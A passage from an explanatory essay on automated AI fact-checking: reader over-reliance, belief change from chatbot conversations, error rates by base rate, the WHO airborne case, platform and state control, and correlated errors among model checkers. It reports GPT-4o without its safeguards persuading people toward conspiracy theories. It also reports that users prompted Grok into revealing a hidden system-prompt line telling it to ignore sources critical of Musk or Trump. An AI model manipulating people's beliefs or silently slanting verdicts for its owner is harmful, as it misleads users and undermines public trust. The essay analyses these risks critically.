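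These figures suggest that a model must be right more than about 70 per cent of the time for its explanations to beat the passages alone, because an explanation added 8 points where the model was right and subtracted 19 where it was wrong (19 / 27 ≈ 0.70). The true threshold could be quite different, because each condition had only 16 people and a stronger model would make different mistakes. An editor might also set a higher threshold, since readers misled by a fluent explanation may be harder to correct than readers who are unsure.

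Si and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance in two ways. They showed people ChatGPT's best case for the claim beside its best case against, or showed the explanation together with the passages. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone.

The accuracy a company claims for its system also affects how readers respond. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) told participants that falling gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then corrected the claim. When told that the checker was 67 per cent accurate, participants whose views on gun control fitted the false claim were more likely to go on believing it. This pattern was weaker when the stated accuracy was 97 per cent. A high accuracy figure can therefore make a verdict more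 persuasive, even if the figure comes from an easy benchmark.

### Showing readers the evidence

Readers who can see the evidence can notice when it doesn't support the verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this with 208 crowdworkers in *Show me the evidence* (2026). Each person saw claims from fact-checking sites with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate.

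The participants may have read more than ordinary users would, because the evidence was on the same page, their task was to assess the system, and the researchers were paying them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbot answers came with links to outside sources, and people opened at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Most readers therefore won't use a link under a verdict to check it.

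Readers with good evidence may hardly need the verdict. In a pilot for the study, participants focused on the documents and largely ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then added a five-minute limit and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research. The final experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge an AI system than of what they come to believe. The researchers also hid the sources' names, which participants tried to guess. Outside the laboratory, a familiar name might lead readers to accept a document without reading it.

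### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest changes in belief come from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in a theory they had named themselves, and that the effect was almost unchanged two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers removed parts of the treatment one at a time to find out why it works. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and most started at around 80.

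| What the participant received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Study 1 (GPT-4, 1,290 people)** | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Warning that the AI would try to persuade | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2 (GPT-5.2, 903 people)** | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
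| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first study, removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the study was too small to detect differences of less than about six points. In that version, the AI still called the theory false but relied on stories and appeals to feeling, and it had about a third of the full effect. This is the closest the study comes to testing a bare verdict. In the second study, a single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the effect, so a fact-check that addresses a reader's own reasons may work without a conversation.

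In the second study, 23 per cent of people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who discussed something else. Most people became less certain but did not change sides.

These results can't be compared directly with the headline experiments, because a person who has believed something for years has reasons that a chatbot can answer, while someone reading a new headline may have no view. The effect was also smaller for pseudoscience and similar beliefs, which fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025).

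The conversations also don't show that people check evidence carefully. The AI supplied facts without retrieved passages to compare them with, so a participant could find an invented fact just as persuasive. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it.

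Few of these experiments followed people for long. DeVerna et al. and He et al. measured only immediate reactions, so it is unclear whether a machine's verdict on a headline still matters a week later. Research on ordinary labels suggests it might. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) put "true" and "false" labels on headlines and tested people again a week later without them. Labels shown just after people read a headline helped more than labels shown before or during reading.

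### Headlines without a label

Labels can also affect headlines that don't have one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carry a warning, people rate unmarked headlines, including false ones, as more accurate. Readers seem to assume that somebody has checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire* describes an early version of the research in which 12 of 24 headlines were false and six of those carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". People believed 14.8 per cent of the false headlines in this version, compared with 18.5 per cent when there were no warnings, so labelling half of the false headlines still reduced belief in them overall.

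Warnings could do more harm than good if they are rare. 1Cademy's research summary *The implied truth effect* reports that warnings raise belief in unmarked headlines by almost a third as much as they lower it in marked ones. If both effects stayed the same size however many headlines were marked, warnings would increase total belief in false headlines whenever fewer than about one in four carried one. That assumption is doubtful, because readers who rarely see a warning may not draw conclusions from its absence. But Community Notes cover far fewer than one in four posts on X, even among those that users have asked Grok to check.

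In a further experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared. Readers could then no longer mistake an unmarked headline for a verified one. A system that publishes only refutations doesn't show readers which claims have been verified, and X's rule against displaying notes that confirm a post has the same drawback.

Labelling some posts could make unlabelled ones look more credible. The headline experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-5.1 don't test this effect, because a verdict was available for every headline. The effect could distort studies that mix labelled and unlabelled posts. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. Engagement was 57.5 per cent for unlabelled posts, and labels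 reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points. If the labels made the unlabelled posts look more credible, some of that small difference came from higher engagement with those posts.

### Political differences and trust in human fact-checkers

In Hegemann's experiment, AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. She suggests that Republicans may regard AI as less biased. However, engagement included comments, so an angry reply to a false post counted as engagement. The experiment also had no Democrats for comparison.

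Political reactions to a fact-check depend partly on the name of the system that wrote it. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but found no such split for Perplexity. People who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. On 13.6 per cent of the posts that both assistants judged, one answered true and the other false, so the two groups will sometimes get opposite answers.

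For one study, He and colleagues built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, each with its own news sources and instructions. When participants could choose, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. When they had to use both, correct verdicts from either chatbot still changed their trust in the headlines. The main exception was true headlines that were far from a participant's own politics, where a chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust less.

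Evidence is mixed on whether people trust machines more than human fact-checkers. Amaddio and colleagues cite a national survey in which Americans rated labels from algorithms as less effective than those from professional fact-checkers. But in an experiment cited by He and colleagues, AI labels worked better than labels from other sources for people with little trust in news organisations. People's survey answers about a source may not match how they react to its verdicts.

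Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no detectable difference to how much belief fell, although about a fifth of those told they were talking to an expert suspected it was an AI. In another experiment, which its researchers describe in Tech Policy Press, people changed their beliefs more when they thought the text came from a human expert, while a ChatGPT label made no difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

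General trust in AI has a clearer but modest effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that belief fell about two points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Even among people with fairly low trust in AI, belief fell about 11 points more than among people who discussed an unrelated subject.

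## Risks of letting a machine decide what is true

Readers often believe wrong verdicts, so it matters how many a system would publish. A test score is a poor guide to that number, because the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the claims being checked are false.

Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. If b is the share of claims that are false, c is the share of false claims it catches and w is the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

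share of flags that are right = cb / (cb + w(1 − b))

Akhtar and colleagues count 71.9 per cent of the claims in AVeriTeC's 2025 test set as refuted. The table treats the rest as true and compares the test set with two other places where someone might run the same checker.

| 10,000 claims from | Share false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
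| A test set like AVeriTeC's | 71.9% | 6,471 | 281 | 96% |
| Posts that users ask Grok about | 38% | 3,420 | 620 | 85% |
| An ordinary feed | 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |

The 38 per cent comes from Grok's own verdicts, and the 5 per cent is an assumption. A company could truthfully advertise that 96 per cent of its software's flags are right, then sell it to a platform where two in three are wrong.

For nine in ten flags to be correct in the ordinary feed, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.5 per cent of true claims. Current systems wrongly flag far more than that on difficult material. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, rejected 22 per cent of the true claims in Aarnes and Setty's test on numbers. Everyday true claims may be easier to check, but a developer would have to label a sample from the feed to find out.

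Even with the flags in the last row, a fact-checker could sensibly read the flagged claims first. The 1,400 flagged claims include nine-tenths of the false ones, and only 50 false claims remain among the other 8,600. But if a platform published the flags as verdicts, it would call 950 true claims false.

### When the official source is wrong

The calculation only works if somebody knows which claims are false. An automated checker bases its verdicts on its sources, so they are no more reliable than those sources.

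On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted a "fact check" on Twitter stating that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022), the WHO called the opposite view misinformation, although many scientists thought that airborne spread was likely. It later conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely, and in November 2020 it began promoting ventilation without explaining why. On 30 April 2021 it stated that transmission through aerosols, particles small enough to float, was important. The WHO did not plainly describe airborne transmission as important on its website until December 2021.

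The WHO's original post was also meant to discourage what looked like excessive caution. Protective equipment was scarce worldwide, and according to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, officials in newly affected countries were wearing hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks. An entailment model can't detect when a public health body has practical reasons like these to state a claim more firmly than the evidence allows.

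A checker running in April 2020 would have compared the claim that COVID-19 is airborne with the WHO's post denying it and returned *refuted*, the correct label for those two texts. A filter that favours reputable sources would have made this verdict more likely. The WHO's later change of position was also hard for software to find. The WHO didn't highlight it in press conferences or a major campaign, and its April 2021 statement avoided the word "airborne", so a keyword search for that word could have kept returning the old denial.

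Counting sources would not have helped much, because a search could have found many respectable documents that all relied on the same mistaken idea. Jimenez and colleagues trace that idea to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin argued that diseases very rarely spread through the air. For the next five decades, experts treated airborne spread as negligible or minor for all the major respiratory diseases.

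Several of the scientists who wrote this history had argued for airborne transmission during the pandemic, so they were not neutral about who had been at fault. But the dates and wording of the WHO's statements don't depend on their interpretation. Many of the claims that contradicted the WHO in 2020 were false, so the case doesn't show that a checker should distrust health authorities in general. The best verdict in April 2020 would have been *conflicting evidence*, with the WHO's denial shown beside the scientists' objections. A system would have had to retrieve those objections and give them some weight against a much more prominent source to reach that verdict.

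In small languages and local news, the usual problem is a lack of sources. If a resident claims that a town council has overspent on a new road, the only relevant page may be the council's own press release. A checker that finds it will probably repeat the council's account as its verdict. A checker that finds nothing should return *not enough evidence*, but it may treat the lack of evidence as a refutation, as GPT-4o did with the shooting of Robert Fico. AVeriTeC gives little idea of how often this happens, because its claims are in English and all come from finished fact-checks.

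### The dispute over fact-checking itself

Some political scientists doubt that even people can fact-check claims properly. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers give a single rating to statements containing several facts and rate predictions before anyone can know the outcome. They argue that these practices depend on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. Fact-checkers who assume this will treat a politician's different reading of the evidence as a lie.

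Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that do not regularly check facts, and had given no numbers to support some of their criticisms. She also reported a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that consistent verdicts need not be accurate, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with one another.

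Later data partly support both sides. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* compares 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software found 749 claims from Snopes that matched one from PolitiFact, and the two organisations had rated 521 of them (69.6 per cent) identically. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. Most of the other differences in rating came from different rating scales, a different focus, or claims that were not quite the same.

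That is strong evidence that the two organisations rarely contradict each other outright. But 59 of the 228 differences came from what each organisation chose to focus on, which is close to what Uscinski and Butler meant by interpretation. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The one real contradiction depended on whether "anyone" in a remark about voter fraud meant any immigrant or any American.

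The organisations' verdicts are not fully independent either. Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine Unproven, and three days later PolitiFact rated it False in an article that cited Snopes.

Most of these objections also apply to machines, including those about compound claims and predictions. Uscinski's point about agreement applies especially strongly because developers train and test their models on fact-checkers' verdicts. A model that agrees with PolitiFact therefore adds no independent support for its rating. Consistency doesn't show that a machine is accurate either, since it can repeat the same mistake.

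Uscinski's suspicion that fact-checking is politics in disguise applies less directly to a model than to a journalist, because a model has no party loyalty. But people choose the claims it learns from, the labels on those claims and the sources it searches, and their politics can influence all three. Unlike a model, a journalist can explain and defend a choice of focus when a reader complains.

### What researchers want the systems for

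How much these objections matter depends on what people do with a verdict. A mistaken flag can do little damage if it only prompts a journalist to look something up, but it can silence someone who was right if a platform uses it to remove a post. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers to find out what uses researchers intended. They judged 56 per cent of the papers vague. The most common problem, in 31 per cent, was that researchers promised to identify misinformation without explaining what would happen to it afterwards. FEVER's own paper is one of their examples of a vague aim.

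Even the clearer papers often proposed methods that did not suit their aims. Of those aimed at replacing professional fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classifying claims and only 31 per cent included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of a fact-checker's work. Half of the proposals for automated moderation would delete whatever the software classified as false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt that this would work, because deletion can draw attention to a message or push it onto other platforms. The papers cited evidence of effectiveness for only 18 per cent of the clearly stated uses.

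*Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, using a language model and a set of rules instead of human readers.

| Aim stated in the paper | Earlier papers, labelled by hand | 2023–2024 papers, labelled by software |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated fact-checking | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| Help for human fact-checkers | 18.0% | 27.5% |
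| Taking over fact-checkers' work | 24.0% | 3.9% |
| Writing justifications | 9.0% | 21.6% |

The move away from full automation is probably real, since the drop in the third row is so large, but the new method may explain some of the change. When Chamoun and colleagues tested their software on papers that people had labelled, its F1 score was only about 0.50 for full automation and 0.57 for helping fact-checkers. The software also found more papers that proposed automatic debunking without making clear whether it would assist fact-checkers or replace them.

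Researchers also have limited influence over what others build with their work. The AVeriTeC paper warns against using its data for automated moderation, but the researchers can't control what a company does with a model trained on it.

### Control by platforms and governments

Whoever runs a checker can change its verdicts by changing its sources, instructions or thresholds. Grok, for example, is a chatbot developed by xAI, a company Elon Musk owned. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt, the text its developer adds to every conversation, contained a single sentence telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They found the sentence only because they had prompted Grok to reveal its instructions. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the line.

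Facebook's treatment of claims about the origin of COVID-19 shows how a platform can enforce a verdict too early. In February 2021, the company began removing posts that said the virus was man-made, a claim it described as debunked (The Washington Times, 2021). It stopped in late May, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts, according to AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021).

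Facebook's reversal meant only that it no longer considered the question settled enough to justify deleting posts, not that the claim was true, so *not enough evidence* would have been a better verdict in February as well. The claim that the virus was man-made is also easy to confuse with the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, though a natural virus could have escaped too. A checker that matched posts to the nearest debunked claim could easily have treated the two as one.

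Meta later asked its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* listed milder options, including showing the posts to fewer people and leaving the verdict to independent fact-checkers. Any of these would have made mistakes easier to undo than deletion did.

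Governments have claimed similar powers. Under Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, a minister can order someone to publish a correction beside a statement that the minister considers false. Anyone who objects must ask the minister to reconsider before going to court. The first order, in November 2019, went to the opposition politician Brad Bowyer over a Facebook post about government-linked investments.

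In 2023, the Indian government changed its internet rules so that its own fact-checking unit could flag false information about the government's business. Platforms that left flagged posts online risked losing their protection from liability for what users write. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024.

People made the decisions under both laws. Officials have time to read only so many posts, and software would remove that practical limit on such powers. If a government also supplied the evidence, an entailment model could label critics' posts as refuted because they contradict the government's press releases, and every comparison could be technically correct.

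The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, limits what platforms can do with a verdict. If a platform removes a post or reduces its reach because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, it must normally tell the author why and whether it used automated means. Larger platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, or to court. Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools.

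The Act does not make false statements illegal, and it leaves others to decide what is true. It requires platforms to give reasons and hear complaints mainly when they restrict a post or an account. These requirements probably don't cover a label that leaves a post's reach unchanged, or a chatbot's public reply calling the post false, although either could damage the author's reputation.

### The cost of leaving claims unchecked

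People cannot do all the fact-checking themselves. If they could, these dangers would be a good reason to leave it to them. Snopes and PolitiFact together published about nine articles a day during the period for which *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* compares them, while X's largest feed of questioned posts held nearly 683,000 in four weeks. Most of those posts probably did not deserve an article, but without a machine, nearly all of them would get no verdict.

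Unchecked falsehoods also do harm. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* links misinformation to reluctance to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and false claims of election fraud to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It is hard to measure how much corrections would have reduced either. But the experiments in which chatbots changed people's beliefs suggest that accurate answers can do some good, and a machine can give them much sooner than a journalist can.

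Human verdicts can also be wrong for a long time. The WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne was a human fact-check, and Jimenez and colleagues argue that the slow correction delayed better advice on masks, ventilation and meeting outdoors. A system that searched the research literature every week might have detected the growing disagreement sooner than a reader who trusted the WHO's post.

In the ordinary feed, where 5 per cent of claims are false, the checker wrongly flags 950 true claims and catches 450 false ones. Its flags do more good than harm only if the benefit of catching a false claim is more than roughly 2.1 times the damage of wrongly flagging a true one. The benefit may be that large for a claim that a poisonous plant cures cancer. It is unlikely to be that large for a claim about politicians' pay, and the flags are even harder to justify if the platform deletes posts instead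 of adding a note. Because the balance depends on the subject, a single policy for all subjects makes little sense.

### Showing evidence in place of a label

A platform could drop the verdict and show readers the passages it found, with their sources and dates. A reader in 2021 could then have noticed that the WHO's denial was a year old, which a verdict of *refuted* would have hidden. Showing the passages alone would also leave interpretation, which worried Uscinski and Butler, to the reader.

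A system that shows evidence still chooses which evidence to show. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the idea that evidence solves the problem "epistemologically naive" and describe several ways even credible evidence can mislead. People may assume a document is the most relevant one just because the system ranked it first. If ten documents repeat one original source, readers may count them as ten separate confirmations, as could easily have happened with the old theory of how diseases spread. Readers may also draw a prejudiced conclusion from an accurate fact, such as deciding that a suspect is guilty because he ran away.

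A system could reduce the second problem by grouping documents that rely on the same source and showing when each one appeared, but people might still not read the documents.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

A checker that declines to judge doubtful claims will publish fewer mistakes, provided it declines the claims it would be likely to get wrong. If the checker in the ordinary feed declined to judge half of all claims at random, it would flag 225 false claims and 475 true ones, and still only 32 per cent of its flags would be right.

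Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested abstention on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each model received the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, so it did not have to search. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 claims, while a model from the same family with 27 billion gave the right verdict on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide.

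They also built a stricter procedure called a Tribunal. Two language models propose findings for and against the claim, each with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. Another model, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to support. The program then derives a verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains if there are none.

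The Tribunal abstained on almost half of the claims, even though it was given the evidence. When it reached a verdict, it was right 77 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the auditor. That is better than the single models' overall scores, but about one published verdict in five would still be wrong, and people would have to check the claims on which it abstained.

In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The single models and the Tribunal still gave verdicts on 7 to 14 per cent of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because the models could have memorised the fact-checks, but nothing in the passages supported them. Abstention therefore catches most cases of missing evidence, but it offers no protection when a clear, well-placed passage is false.

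### Asking a person to approve the verdict

Requiring human approval means someone can phone the council, notice a joke or take responsibility for a mistake, but it also removes much of the speed that made automation attractive. If a proper check takes four hours, reviewing the 1,400 flags from the ordinary feed would take 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

A hurried reviewer may agree with the machine even when it is wrong. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 87 per cent of the time when ChatGPT was right and 35 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Reviewers who did equally well would approve about 392 of the 450 correct flags and 618 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 39 per cent of the approved flags would be right, compared with 32 per cent of flags before review.

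If reviewers had the same rates as people who read only the retrieved passages (79 and 54 per cent), 45 per cent of the flags they approved would be right. Professional fact-checkers should do much better than crowdworkers judging difficult claims in a couple of minutes, so both figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They still suggest that an editor should have reviewers read the evidence before seeing the machine's verdict.

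### Appeals and published error rates

An appeal can bring in information the checker may have lacked, because authors often know where their figures came from. It works only when the author learns about the verdict, has time to object and can reach somebody with the power to change it. If one in ten of the 950 wrongly flagged authors appealed and every appeal succeeded, 855 true claims would still be labelled false. An appeal that takes a week also comes too late for most news. Appeals are least useful when the verdict agrees with an official position. For example, a scientist who appealed against the WHO's "fact check" in April 2020 would probably have lost.

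Published error rates would let outsiders do the calculation at the start of this section themselves. They would need the share of true claims that the system wrongly flags, measured on the material it handles in practice. A single accuracy figure from a benchmark does not give this share, and an average over all languages can hide poor results in some of them.

Measuring missed falsehoods is harder than counting wrong flags. In the ordinary feed, only 50 of the 8,600 unflagged claims are false, so a random sample of 500 would contain about three of them. An auditor would need to check thousands of claims by hand for a reliable estimate. The people labeling the sample can also make the same mistakes as the system. An auditor relying on official guidance in April 2020 would have counted the refutation of airborne spread as correct.

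### Using several checkers

Using checkers run by different organisations offers some protection against an owner who interferes with one of them. The hidden instruction in Grok, for example, would not have affected a rival's system. People also hope that several checkers will catch one another's accidental errors, but this works less well the more errors they share.

If two checkers are wrong on a share p₁ and p₂ of true claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both are wrong on a share of

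p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study false claims that two models both accept. The study tested 15 open models on five datasets. With one kind of classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

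The next table applies those correlations to the ordinary feed under three assumptions: a claim gets a flag only if both checkers flag it, each checker is as accurate as the single checker, and the correlation is the same for missed falsehoods and wrong flags.

| Relation between the two checkers' mistakes | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 405 | 95 | 81% |
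| Correlation of 0.26 | 417 | 317 | 57% |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 421 | 403 | 51% |

A second checker improves on 32 per cent, but correlated mistakes remove about half the gain that independent checkers would bring. Choosing models from different families helped even less in Gorbett and colleagues' data. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs, and a second kind of classifier showed no benefit. Each model's accuracy mattered more than who had made it.

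Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from MultiNLI, each of which 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

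For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent voters as accurate as these models would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors are defensible readings, and agreement may be a more reliable sign of accuracy on clearer claims.

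Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree with each other when both are wrong, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

Disagreement between checkers is more informative than agreement. If two systems give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, so a person should look at the claim. Agreement is weaker evidence because both systems may have found the same page. In April 2020, for example, checkers from nine companies could all have cited the WHO to refute airborne transmission of COVID-19.
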